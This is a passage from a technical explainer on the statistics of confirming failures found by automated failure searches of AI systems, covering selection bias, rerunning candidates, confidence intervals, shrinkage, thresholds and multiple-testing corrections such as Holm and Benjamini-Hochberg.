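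If the search re-evaluates the parent at every comparison, it copes only with noise rates up to the order of $\log n / n^2$. For a string of 1,000 digits, that is roughly one misreading in 100,000 evaluations, up to a constant factor. If the search keeps the old score instead, the average number of steps is at most about

$$\frac{1+q}{(1-q)^2}\, n^2$$

in the version that changes one digit at a time. At $q = 0.1$, this is only 36% more than the bound without noise. A parent with a score that is too high stays only until the search makes a string that truly earns that score, which usually doesn't take long. Re-evaluation gives the noise a new chance at every step to make a good parent look worse than its offspring.

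The proof covers one artificial problem, though Antipov and Doerr expect similar results elsewhere. It also addresses only how soon the search reaches the true optimum, not whether the scores stored along the way are correct. So even if a failure search should ignore noise while it runs, engineers still have to rerun what it returns.

Averaging several runs of each input during the search reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) shows that for equally good options with bell-curve noise, the inflation of the winner's average is divided by the square root of the number of runs. With ten options, four runs of each would halve the inflation from 1.54 to 0.77 standard deviations of the noise in a single run.

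### Why confirmation needs fresh observations

To find out how often a candidate input fails, an engineer should count only *fresh observations*, meaning runs made after the input was selected. Given the input's failure rate $p$, the outcomes of these runs are independent of the outcomes that led to its selection. The expected share of failures in fresh runs is therefore exactly $p$, however the search chose the input.

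It is tempting to save a run by counting the discovering run as the first of five. But that run was certain to be a failure, because otherwise the input wouldn't be on the list. The expected share of failures in $n$ runs is then

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $n = 5$, the expected estimate is 0.24, almost five times the true failure rate. Ten runs would still give 0.145. For an input with a failure rate of 0.6, five runs give 0.68, which is only slightly too high. Counting the discovering run therefore inflates the estimate most for accidents, which the reruns are supposed to filter out.

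Fresh observations also become biased if someone uses them to select again. Suppose an engineer reruns the 495 rare failures from the example five times each. About 11 will fail at least twice by luck alone. If the engineer then reports that those 11 fail at least 40% of the time, the selection effect returns. Estimating their failure rates requires another round of runs, and where to set a threshold also depends on the number of candidates tested.

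Researchers who work with MAP-Elites already follow this rule when they compare algorithms. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) calls the collection that the search returns an "illusory archive". The researchers re-evaluate every solution in it several times, build a "corrected archive" from the new averages, and report results only for the corrected archive. According to *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023), earlier studies typically used 50 new evaluations per cell and didn't count them towards the search's budget.

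Smith and Winkler instead recommend combining each estimate with a prior estimate of how good such options usually are. If the engineer in the example knew the proportions in advance, she could correctly calculate from a single failure, without any reruns, that a candidate has an 11% chance of being a frequent failure and that candidates will fail about 11% of the time on average. As Ben-Haim objects, though, somebody has to supply the prior probabilities. In a failure search, the mix of failure rates is usually unknown.

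Fresh runs remove only errors that change from run to run. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study a case where new data doesn't remove the error. Researchers often judge a new policy by using a statistical model to predict what would have happened under decisions that nobody took. Bastani and colleagues show that the policy can look far too good even if one half of the data is used to choose it and the other half to evaluate it, because the models for both halves can share the same systematic errors. Their simulation of assigning refugees to cities was designed so that no policy could beat random assignment, but the standard method still estimated employment gains of around 60%. A failure search has the same weakness if its grader makes consistent mistakes, like the verifier that misreads a photograph every time. The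 search will then tend to collect inputs that trigger those mistakes.

### When the search finds weak regions

The 10,000-input example assumes that the search picks its inputs blindly, but a good search concentrates on areas where the system is weak. The table varies the share of tested inputs that fail frequently, while keeping the failure rates at 60% and 5% and the number of single runs at 10,000.

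| Frequent failures among inputs tested | Candidates | Frequent failures among candidates | Average failure rate on rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 555 | 11% | 11% |
| 5% | 775 | 39% | 26% |
| 10% | 1,050 | 57% | 36% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 75% | 46% |
| 50% | 3,250 | 92% | 56% |

Most candidates are frequent failures once frequent failures make up more than about 7.7% of the inputs tested. The background failure rate matters just as much. If the other 9,900 inputs failed 0.5% of the time instead of 5%, 55% of the candidates from even a blind search would be frequent failures.

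A search can move quickly from the top of the table to the bottom if similar inputs have similar failure rates. Suppose it tests random inputs first, then a variation of each candidate, then a variation of each new candidate. If every variation has the same failure rate as its parent, frequent failures make up 11% of candidates in the first round, 59% in the second and 95% in the third. Testing variations has nearly the same effect as rerunning the candidates, which the search never does. If a variation of a frequent failure is itself a frequent failure only half the time, and otherwise fails 5% of the time, the second and third rounds reach 41% and 75%. If the failures are isolated, so that a candidate's variations are no more likely to fail than any other input, every round stays at 11%.

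By the formula, the average failure rate on rerunning is at least $\bar p$, the share of all tests that failed, provided the search ran each input once. This share can be calculated from the search's log. Jain and colleagues' trained questioner got wrong replies to 47.58% of its fair questions. If the answerer were given the questions it got wrong a second time, with the same grading, it should get at least 47.58% of them wrong again on average. For a search in which only 5% of tests fail, the guaranteed minimum is only 5%.

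Comparing searches can also show that one has found inputs on which a system fails more often. *CART* (2026) reports that an adaptive search for harmful behaviour found more failures than replaying a fixed set of prompts, for every system where the researchers could compare the two. If both methods used the same number of runs, luck alone wouldn't explain a consistent difference. The researchers caution that the results don't estimate failure rates in deployment.

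*LLEMA* (2025), a search for new materials, provides more direct evidence. A language model proposes materials, and fast approximate models predict their properties. The researchers added random noise to every prediction and checked 150 of the candidates with a slower physics calculation. They found that 141 met the requirements, about the same share as without the added noise. But predictions with a little noise are still a good guide, whereas a single run of a chatbot gives only a pass or a fail. The researchers also knew that the candidates were sound only because they had checked them with a calculation the search didn't use.

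The bias shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but a good deal more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. If the three options have true values of −1, 0 and 1 instead of all being zero, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time. The original paper gave the average disappointment in this case as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it to 0.54. For values of −2, 0 and 2, the correction raised it from 0.05 to 0.21.

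Steering the search well also can't correct the candidates' apparent failure rate. Suppose every input the search tried failed 60% of the time. Each candidate on the list would have failed in its only run, for an apparent failure rate of 100%, but the candidates would fail 60% of the time when rerun.

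## What the mean and the spread of repeated observations show

When an engineer has rerun a candidate $n$ times and seen $k$ failures, counting only fresh observations, the natural estimate of its failure rate is the share of runs that failed:

$$\hat p = \frac{k}{n}$$

If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the mean of the observations is the fraction of runs that failed, which estimates the input's failure rate. This estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Three failures in five runs give an estimate of 60%, yet an input with a failure rate of 30% fails exactly three times in five runs 13% of the time, and an input with a rate of 85% does so 14% of the time.

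### How far off the share can be

A *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated proportion of uses, usually 95%. The textbook 95% interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 *standard errors*. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and for a share $\hat p$ observed in $n$ runs it is about $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. With few runs, this method can give absurd results. For three failures in five runs, the interval goes from 17% to 103%. For five failures in five runs, the calculated standard error is zero and the interval is the single value 100%, even though five runs cannot prove that the input always fails.

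The *Wilson interval*, which dates from 1927, avoids both problems. It contains every failure rate $p$ for which the observed share lies within $z$ standard errors of $p$, where the standard error comes from $p$ itself and not from the observed share. Solving for $p$ gives

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

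with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For three failures in five runs, the first fraction is $(0.6 + 0.384)/1.768 = 0.557$ and the part after the ± sign is 0.326, so the interval runs from 23% to 88%.

| Failures | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 17% to 103% | 23% to 88% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% | 50% to 69% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% |
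| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |

Going from five runs to ten narrows the Wilson interval only from 65 percentage points to 52, and after a hundred runs it is still 19 points wide. For large $n$, the width shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many runs. An engineer would need about 370 runs of that input to estimate a failure rate near 60% to within five points either way.

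Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the textbook 95% interval contains the true value. With ten runs and a failure rate of 50%, it does so 89.1% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the Wilson interval. More runs don't reliably help. At the same failure rate, the textbook interval contains the true value 95.1% of the time with 17 runs but only 90.4% with 18. For an input that fails 0.5% of the time, the figure drops from 94.5% with 591 runs to 79.2% with 592. This happens because, from 592 runs on, the interval calculated from exactly one failure ends just below 0.5%, and exactly one failure occurs about 15% of the time.

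Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, or a very similar Bayesian one, for 40 runs or fewer. However, the Wilson interval is less reliable when the failure rate is close to 0 or 1. If an input fails 1.7% of the time, a single failure in ten runs puts the lower end of the interval at 1.8%, above the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when none of the ten runs fail, which happens 84% of the time.

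Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reached the same conclusion for tests of language models. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the textbook interval for large samples.) They simulated 80,000 small test sets of 3 to 100 questions, each with a known true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval stayed close to their stated level at every size. The simulation favored the Bayesian interval because it drew all accuracies with equal probability, as that method assumes. The Wilson interval makes no such assumption. Bootstrap intervals, which redraw at random from the results already collected, also did badly. If all five runs failed, for example, every redraw also consists of five failures.

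These formulas work better for repeated runs of one input than for a set of different questions, because the runs all share one failure rate. But the runs also have to be independent. If the correlation between runs is 0.2, the interval for six failures in ten runs widens from 31–83% to about 19–90%.

### Spread adds nothing to a pass or a fail

The usual measure of spread is the *standard deviation*, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For verdicts of 0 and 1, it is

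$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

so anyone who knows the failure rate already knows the spread. It is largest, at 0.5, for an input that fails half the time, and falls to zero for inputs that always fail or never do.

A limit on the standard deviation is a poor way to confirm failures, because the standard deviation of pass/fail observations depends only on the failure rate $p$. Requiring a standard deviation of at most 0.3, for example, is the same as requiring $p(1-p) \le 0.09$, which holds if $p$ is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. This rule would keep an input that fails 5% of the time (standard deviation 0.22) and reject one that fails 80% of the time (0.40). Adding a minimum failure rate to exclude inputs that rarely fail makes the rule equivalent to requiring a failure rate of at least 90%, which can be checked without the standard deviation.

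With few runs, such a rule also depends on a software setting. Some programs divide the sum of squared distances by $n$, and others by $n-1$, which corrects for measuring the distances from the sample's own mean. For nine failures in ten runs, the standard deviation is exactly 0.30 with $n$ and 0.32 with $n-1$. With $n-1$, a limit of 0.3 would reject this candidate and accept only those that failed in all ten runs or none. Reporting $k$ and $n$ is simpler.

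### Where spread does matter

Some graders give a score instead of a pass-or-fail verdict, and then the mean no longer determines the spread. Suppose a judge scores replies from 0 (harmful) to 10 (harmless). One candidate scores 5 on every run, and another scores 0 half the time and 10 the other half. Both have a mean of 5, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 5 for the second. The first produces a middling reply every time, while the second is equally likely to produce a harmless reply or a harmful one.

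A low standard deviation can be misleading when the mean is near either end of the scale, because the scores have little room to vary. On a scale of 0 to 10, a candidate with a mean of 5 can have a standard deviation of up to 5, but a candidate with a mean of 1 can't have one above 3. A candidate with a very low mean may therefore look consistent partly because its mean is so low.

The mean and standard deviation also can't distinguish every pattern of scores. A candidate that scores 2 or 6 with equal chance has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. So does a candidate that scores 5 on four runs out of five and 0 on the fifth. The difference is important if a 0 means that the model gave someone instructions for poisoning a neighbour. With ten runs, the engineer can list all ten scores instead.

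Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, deal with this problem by reporting severe failures separately. Their tool, SimpleAudit, compares the safety of language models in languages and fields that have no labelled test. As in Petri, an auditor model talks to the target model and a judge model grades the conversation, here from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. SimpleAudit rescales the grades to 0–100 and averages them over all scenarios, so a higher score means a safer model. (Averaging treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, which is debatable.) SimpleAudit also reports the share of scenarios graded 0, because a good average can hide them.

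In one comparison, on scenarios written for Norwegian public services, the larger version of a model called Borealis scored 1.6 points higher than Google's Gemma 3 in the language category, but its share of severe failures in that category was also 3.8 percentage points higher. Differences this small may not recur in a rerun, but they illustrate how one model can score higher than another and still fail severely more often.

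### The spread is itself an estimate

A standard deviation calculated from five runs is a rough guess. If the scores follow a bell curve with true standard deviation $\sigma$, and $S$ is the estimate from $n$ runs (dividing by $n-1$), then $(n-1)S^2/\sigma^2$ follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. Turning that around gives a 95% interval for $\sigma$:

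| Runs | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 × estimate | 2.87 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.69 × estimate | 1.83 × estimate |
| 30 | 0.80 × estimate | 1.34 × estimate |

If five runs give a standard deviation of 2 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 1.2 to 5.7 points. If a team ranks its candidates by consistency after five runs each, the order will mostly be due to chance.

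Judges' scores often don't follow a bell curve, in which case the table may understate the uncertainty. For example, a candidate that scores 8 on nine runs out of ten and 0 on the tenth has a true standard deviation of 2.4, but there is a 59% chance that five runs will all score 8. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, as would both ends of the interval, which are multiples of the estimate, and an engineer who saw those five scores would call the candidate perfectly stable.

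### Standard deviation and standard error

The standard deviation measures how much single runs differ from one another. The standard error of the mean measures how far the average of $n$ runs is likely to be from the long-run average, and for independent runs it is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$. More runs make the standard error smaller. They make the estimate of the standard deviation more accurate but not systematically smaller, because the variation between runs is a property of the system. For 60 failures in 100 runs, the standard deviation is 0.49 and the standard error is 0.049.

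Publications often print either the standard deviation or the standard error after a ± sign. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) reports that, in biomedicine, clinical articles mostly give the standard deviation and basic-science papers the standard error. With ten runs, the two differ by a factor of more than three, so an unlabeled ± is of little use.

It is easy to use the wrong one when comparing averages. Gautam and colleagues ran each model ten times on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis scored 42.3 in its version with 12 billion parameters and 43.7 in its version with 27 billion, with standard deviations of 4.4 and 5.0 across the ten runs. They discount the gain of 1.4 points partly because it is smaller than either standard deviation. The conclusion is sound, but the comparison should be with the standard error of the difference:

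$$\sqrt{\frac{4.4^2}{10} + \frac{5.0^2}{10}} \approx 2.1$$

A gain of 1.4 is well within that. If they had run each version 100 times, the standard deviations would still be around 4.4 and 5.0, but the standard error of the difference would fall to about 0.7. The same gain would then be twice its standard error, which is fair evidence of a small improvement. Anyone who compared the gain with the standard deviation instead would dismiss it no matter how many runs they made.

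The larger Borealis also beat the Gemma model of the same size by 6.0 points, with a standard error of 2.2. That gap is hard to attribute to chance variation between runs. The standard error covers only reruns of the same 36 scenarios, so it doesn't measure how much the gap might change on new ones.

### Ten runs as their own yardstick

Gautam and colleagues also checked how many runs it takes for a score to settle. They ran eight scenarios ten times each on three ordinary models and on a modified copy of each that no longer refuses harmful requests. They took the average of all ten runs as the reference, drew 1,000 smaller sets of runs for each size from one to nine, and measured how far each set's average was from the reference. For the ordinary models, the typical gap for a scenario was 8.3 points after one run and 0.9 points after nine. Scores for the modified models settled faster and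 were within 2 points of the reference from three runs onwards. They conclude that ten runs are enough to estimate a score to within about one point.

The trouble is that the smaller sets came from the same ten runs as the reference. A set of nine contains everything in the reference except one run, so the two averages are bound to be close. If $\bar x$ is the average of all ten runs and $x$ is the run left out, the average of the other nine differs from the reference by

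$$\frac{10\bar x - x}{9} - \bar x = \frac{\bar x - x}{9}$$

This is one ninth of the distance between the left-out run and the reference. If no run appears twice in a set, the typical gap at nine runs must therefore be one ninth of the typical gap at one run, for any system and any amount of noise. The reported 0.9 matches this, since 8.3 divided by 9 is 0.92. A set of ten would have a gap of exactly zero, even if the scores were random.

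An engineer needs to know how far the average of nine or ten runs typically is from the average she would get with unlimited runs. If the runs are independent, that distance shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so nine runs should cut it to a third of its single-run value. The single-run value is 8.3 points, or slightly more because each run was also part of the reference it was compared with. This gives a distance of nearly 3 points after nine runs and 2.8 after ten. If she made ten new runs and compared their average with that of the first nine, the typical gap would be about 4 points.

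This matters little for the Borealis and Gemma scores, because they average over 36 scenarios and their spread across the ten runs gives a standard error directly. It matters more to an engineer testing one candidate at a time. A 2-point difference between two scenarios is well within the noise, but she would think it meaningful if she believed that ten runs fixed each score to within one point. She can check how quickly an average settles by comparing it with runs not included in it, for example the first five runs against the last five.

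### Pulling estimates towards the group

An engineer who tests many candidates from the same search can improve each estimate by using the others. The observed shares $k/n$ differ between candidates for two reasons. The candidates have different failure rates, and each candidate's runs also vary by chance. With the same number of runs for each, the two parts add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \operatorname{Var}(p) + \frac{\text{average of } p(1-p)}{n}$$

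The first term is the variation between candidates and the second is the variation within them. The second term makes the observed shares more spread out than the true failure rates, so the highest shares are on average too high and the lowest too low. *Shrinkage* corrects this by moving each estimate towards the group average, and it moves uncertain estimates further.

Suppose an engineer reruns 252 candidates five times each. Of these, 112 never fail, 70 fail once, 40 twice, 20 three times, 8 four times and 2 all five times, for a total of 252 failures in 1,260 runs, or 20%. The share of runs that fail, $\hat p$, has a variance of 0.0533 across candidates. She can estimate the part due to chance by averaging $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ over all candidates, where $n$ is the number of runs per candidate. This gives 0.0267, so about half the variance is due to chance and half to real differences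 between candidates.

To turn this into estimates, she needs a curve that describes how failure rates vary within the group. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Its mean is $a/(a+b)$, and the larger $a+b$ is, the more tightly the failure rates cluster around that mean. Here $a=1$ and $b=4$ reproduce both the average of 20% and the real variation of 0.0267. As Brown and colleagues set out, combining a beta distribution with $k$ failures in $n$ runs gives another beta distribution, with parameters $k+a$ and $n-k+b$. Its mean is the new estimate:

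$$\frac{k+a}{n+a+b} = \frac{n}{n+a+b}\cdot\frac{k}{n} \;+\; \frac{a+b}{n+a+b}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}$$

The group affects a candidate's estimated failure rate as much as $a+b=5$ extra runs that failed at the average rate would. For a candidate with five runs of its own, the estimate is therefore halfway between the candidate's observed rate and the group average.

| Failures in 5 runs | Candidates | Observed share | After shrinkage |
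|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 112 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 70 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 40 | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 20 | 60% | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | 80% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 60% |

The group affects the estimate less as the number of runs grows. An observed failure rate of 60% would shrink to 47% if it came from ten runs, but only to 58% if it came from a hundred.

The 20 candidates that failed three times out of five should fail only about 40% of the time if the engineer runs them again, because of the selection effect. Shrinkage corrects for this effect in advance, but confidence intervals don't. If the beta distribution is right, the Wilson interval for three failures in five, 23% to 88%, contains the true failure rate for about 87% of such candidates. For candidates that failed all five times, the interval is 57% to 100% and contains the true rate only about 60% of the time. The nominal 95% coverage applies to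 a candidate chosen before anyone has seen its results, not to one picked from 252 because it failed most often.

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse works in the same way, and Ben-Haim objected that somebody has to supply the prior probabilities. Here the group of candidates supplies the mean and variance of the prior, but the engineer still has to assume its shape, and that assumption can be wrong. In the blind search described earlier, 60 of the 555 candidates fail 60% of the time and the other 495 fail 5% of the time. If a candidate fails three of five runs, a beta distribution with the same mean and variance would shrink its estimated failure rate from 60% to 44%. But such a candidate has a 97% probability of being one of the 60 that fail often, so the correct estimate is 59%. The engineer could notice the problem by comparing the observed counts with those the beta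 distribution predicts. After five reruns of each candidate, it predicts about 41 candidates with exactly two failures, and she would find about 24.

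## Consistency thresholds and the errors they make

Even with a good estimate of a candidate's failure rate, the engineer has to decide whether to put the candidate on the repair list or drop it. A *consistency threshold* is a rule for making that decision that she fixes before the reruns start, such as "confirm the candidate if it fails at least four times in ten fresh runs". Because the rule is fixed, she can calculate its error rates before the first run, which she couldn't do if she decided case by case after seeing the results.

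### Choosing a threshold

She chooses the *level of interest*, which is the lowest failure rate she wants to catch. She also chooses the number of runs per candidate, $n$, and the pass mark, $c$, which is the minimum number of failures she requires to confirm a candidate.

A *false confirmation* is a candidate that meets the mark although its failure rate is below the level of interest. A *missed failure* is a candidate that falls short of the mark although its failure rate is at or above that level. For independent runs, a candidate with failure rate $p$ meets the mark with probability

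$$P(\text{confirm}) = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Plotted against $p$, this is a rising curve that describes everything the rule does. These are some points on it for ten runs and three different marks:

| True failure rate | At least 3 of 10 | At least 4 of 10 | At least 5 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.006% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 32% | 12% | 3.3% |
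| 30% | 62% | 35% | 15% |
| 40% | 83% | 62% | 37% |
| 50% | 95% | 83% | 62% |
| 60% | 99% | 95% | 83% |

Raising the threshold makes every candidate less likely to be confirmed, which reduces false confirmations but increases missed failures. With more runs, the chance of confirmation rises more steeply with a candidate's failure rate. If the threshold is 40 failures in 100 runs, a candidate that fails 30% of the time has only about a 2% chance of being confirmed, while one that fails 50% of the time has about a 98% chance.

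No number of runs makes the rule reliable exactly at the level of interest. Suppose that level is 30% and the mark is 4 failures in 10 runs. A candidate with a failure rate of exactly 30% should meet the mark but falls short 65% of the time, while one with a rate of 29.9% should fall short but meets the mark 35% of the time. These two error rates add up to almost 100% wherever the mark is set, so at least one of them is always about 50% or more.

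The usual solution is to name two failure rates instead of one and accept either verdict for candidates in between. The engineer might require that a candidate with a rate of 20% or less has at most a 5% chance of meeting the mark, and that a candidate with a rate of 40% or more has at most a 5% chance of missing it. That takes about 60 runs per candidate, with a mark of 18 giving error rates of 4.3% and 4.1%. The number of runs needed depends mostly on how close the two rates are. Separating 5% from 60% with the same 5% limits on error takes only six runs and a mark of 2.

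Some rules set the threshold as a share of the runs, such as the two-thirds rule in the search tool ProbeAgent, but a share is hard to interpret without the number of runs. A candidate that fails 30% of the time has a 22% chance of failing at least two runs out of three and a 2.5% chance of failing at least six out of nine.

### Ten fresh runs for each of 555 candidates

The blind search over 10,000 inputs produced a list of 555 candidates, of which 60 fail 60% of the time and 495 are accidents that fail 5% of the time. If the engineer gives each candidate ten fresh runs, which is 5,550 runs in all, these are the average numbers that meet each mark:

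| Mark | Frequent failures confirmed (of 60) | Accidents confirmed (of 495) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 199 |
| 2 | 60 | 43 |
| 3 | 59 | 6 |
| 4 | 57 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 38 | 0.001 |

A search that keeps the worst of ten runs uses a threshold of 1, which leaves more accidents than frequent failures on the list. Thresholds of 3 and 4 both work well. Raising the threshold from 3 to 4 removes about five more accidents but loses between two and three more frequent failures, so 3 is better if missing a frequent failure is more than about twice as bad as chasing an accident.

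The results are this clean because the example has no candidates that fail between 5% and 60% of the time, as real lists presumably do. In ten runs, a candidate that fails 30% of the time meets a mark of 3 with probability 62% and a mark of 4 with probability 35%. Its verdict therefore depends heavily on luck and on the choice of mark, which hardly matters for the other candidates. Two teams that each tested it with ten runs and a mark of 4 would reach opposite verdicts 45% of the time, even if neither made a mistake.

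The engineer could miss fewer frequent failures by adding a third verdict, "unresolved". She would confirm candidates with four or more failures, drop those with none or one, and call those with two or three unresolved. She would then give each unresolved candidate ten more runs and confirm it if at least four of the new runs failed. In the example, about 42 accidents and 3 frequent failures would be unresolved, so this would add about 450 runs, or 8%. It would cut missed frequent failures from 3.3 to about 0.3, while the number of accidents confirmed would stay at about 0.5. "Unresolved" is also a fair verdict for a candidate with a failure rate of 30%, which has a 50% chance of receiving it after the first ten runs.

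### Many candidates at once

In the example, the engineer knows that accidents fail 5% of the time. On a real list she doesn't know the mix of candidates, so she has to choose a threshold that keeps errors rare whatever the mix is. Statisticians do this with *p-values*. The starting assumption, called the *null hypothesis*, is that a candidate fails at most 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability that a candidate with a failure rate of exactly 5% would fail at least as many times as this one did. For ten runs, the p-value is 0.0115 for three failures, 0.0010 for four and 0.00006 for five.

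Testing at the 5% level means confirming every candidate with a p-value of 0.05 or less. Each accident then has at most a 5% chance of being confirmed, so 495 accidents could produce about 25 false confirmations. With ten runs per candidate they produce only about 6, because the number of failures must be a whole number. Two failures have a p-value of 0.086, which is too high, so confirmation requires at least three, and an accident fails that often only 1.2% of the time. With more runs, there is usually a threshold with a false confirmation rate closer to 5%, so the number of false confirmations can rise towards 25.

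The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% limit by the number of tests. With 555 candidates, the limit for each test is $0.05/555 = 0.00009$. This keeps the chance of at least one false confirmation to at most 5%, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives a less strict rule with the same guarantee. The engineer sorts the $m$ candidates by p-value, smallest first. She compares the first p-value with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, the third with $0.05/(m-2)$, and so on. She confirms each candidate in turn until a p-value exceeds its limit, then stops and leaves that candidate and all later ones unconfirmed.

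The guarantee holds even though the limit rises as the engineer moves down the sorted list. Suppose $m_0$ of the candidates are accidents. With probability at least 95%, all of their p-values are above $0.05/m_0$. When she reaches the first accident, she has confirmed at most the $m - m_0$ candidates that aren't accidents, so at least $m_0$ candidates remain and the limit is at most $0.05/m_0$. The accident's p-value is above that limit, so she stops. This holds even if the tests aren't independent.

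Holm's procedure confirms everything that Bonferroni's correction does and sometimes more. Holm gives an example of ten tests in which four null hypotheses are true, four are false by a wide margin and two are false by a moderate one. Bonferroni's correction detects both moderate effects 43.9% of the time, and Holm's procedure detects both 56.5% of the time. The gain is large when many null hypotheses are plainly false, because each rejection relaxes the p-value limit for the remaining tests. The limit relaxes little when 495 of 555 candidates are accidents. Candidates with five failures meet it from the start, but those with four would meet it only if at most 48 candidates remained, and about 505 remain after about 50 confirmations. Holm's procedure therefore requires at least five failures here, and the engineer confirms about 50 of the 60 frequent failures.

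Avoiding one false confirmation may not be worth missing ten real failures. Let $R$ be the number of candidates confirmed and $V$ the number of those that are false confirmations. Holm's procedure limits the probability that $V$ is at least 1. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed instead limiting the *false discovery rate*, which is the average of $V/R$, counted as 0 when nothing is confirmed. Limiting this rate to 5% means that on average at most one confirmed candidate in twenty is a false confirmation.

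Their procedure starts from the same sorted list but works from the other end. The $i$-th smallest p-value gets the limit

$$\frac{i}{m} \times 0.05$$

The engineer starts with the largest p-value and moves down until she finds one within its limit. She confirms this candidate and all those with smaller p-values, even if some of those p-values are above their own limits.

In the example, about 65 candidates have three or more failures. The p-value for three failures is 0.0115, which is above the limit of 0.0059 for the 65th candidate. About 57 candidates have four or more failures, and the p-value for four is 0.0010, well below the limit of 0.0051 for the 57th. The procedure therefore requires at least four failures, and she confirms about 57 candidates as frequent failures. Under 1% of these are accidents, well within the 5% limit, again because failures come in whole numbers.

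Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the difference with a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The p-value for deaths in hospital was 0.0095, the fourth smallest. Only three outcomes had p-values within Bonferroni's limit of 0.0033. The new procedure's limit for the fourth smallest p-value was 0.0133, so it also supported the claim that one treatment reduced deaths. Benjamini and Hochberg also recommend the procedure for screening, such as testing chemicals that might become drugs, where too many false leads would burden the later confirmation stage.

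A list of failures for engineers to repair is much like that, since one accident in twenty wastes only a little work. If a public report will present each confirmed failure as a defect in someone's product, Holm's stricter guarantee may be worth the loss. Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, so it may not hold when reruns of different candidates share a server batch, whereas Holm's still does. If every candidate on the list is an accident, the two guarantees coincide, because any confirmation then makes $V/R$ equal to 1.

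The number of tests in both procedures is 555, not 10,000, because the p-values come only from fresh runs. Calculating p-values from the search's own observations would require counting all 10,000.

These procedures confirm only that a candidate fails more than 5% of the time. Ten runs are far too few to show that it fails more than 20% of the time. Holm's procedure would then in effect require a candidate to fail at least 8 of the ten runs, which only about 10 of the 60 frequent failures would do. Benjamini and Hochberg's would require at least 7, which about 23 would meet.

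### A simulated search with known answers

Simulations can measure how much searching distorts results, because the researcher knows which candidates are good. Mahato and Dhungana (2026) ran several in *ProxyGuard*, though they studied data releases, not failures of AI systems. A research group that can't share its original data may publish a synthetic table instead, and other groups want to know whether a model developed on that substitute will work on the real population. Somebody may have generated many substitutes and kept the one that scored best, which creates the same selection effect as in a failure search. A substitute counts as valid if the average loss on the target data is below a set limit for every registered requirement.

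One study tested 20 invalid candidates against three requirements each and repeated the search 5,000 times. The simplest rule, which accepted any candidate whose observed averages were within the limits, accepted at least one invalid candidate in all 5,000 searches. Testing each candidate separately at the 5% level reduced this to 44.0% of searches, and Holm's procedure reduced it to 1.94%.

In a second study, the search picked the candidate with the smallest p-value out of 20 invalid ones. It accepted that candidate in 43.46% of trials when it reused the selection data for the test, and in 3.08% when it tested on sealed data, which had played no part in the choice. Applying Holm's procedure to all 20 candidates on the original data also lowered the rate, to 2.4%.

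The losses are counts, so each test's error rate is somewhat below the nominal 5%, at about 3% judging by the sealed result. Twenty independent tests with a 3% error rate would produce at least one error 46% of the time, close to both 44.0% and 43.46%. Picking the best of 20 and testing it on the same data is the same as testing all 20 and reporting the best result. An engineer can either correct for every input the search tried or collect fresh observations for the few it returned. For a failure search with thousands of inputs and one run of each, only fresh observations are practical, because a single failure has a p-value of 0.05, which would not be significant after any correction for 10,000 tests.

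Fresh data doesn't remove the need to correct for the number of candidates tested on it. Some searches never finish, and the engineer tests each new candidate as it arrives. Mahato and Dhungana simulated this with an invalid candidate in every round and new target data each time. With a fixed 5% level, the chance of having accepted at least one was 3.4% after the first round, 27.1% after ten and 79.8% after fifty. The remedy is to spend the 5% gradually. They test the candidate in round $t$ at the level

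$$\alpha_t = \frac{6}{\pi^2 t^2} \times 0.05$$

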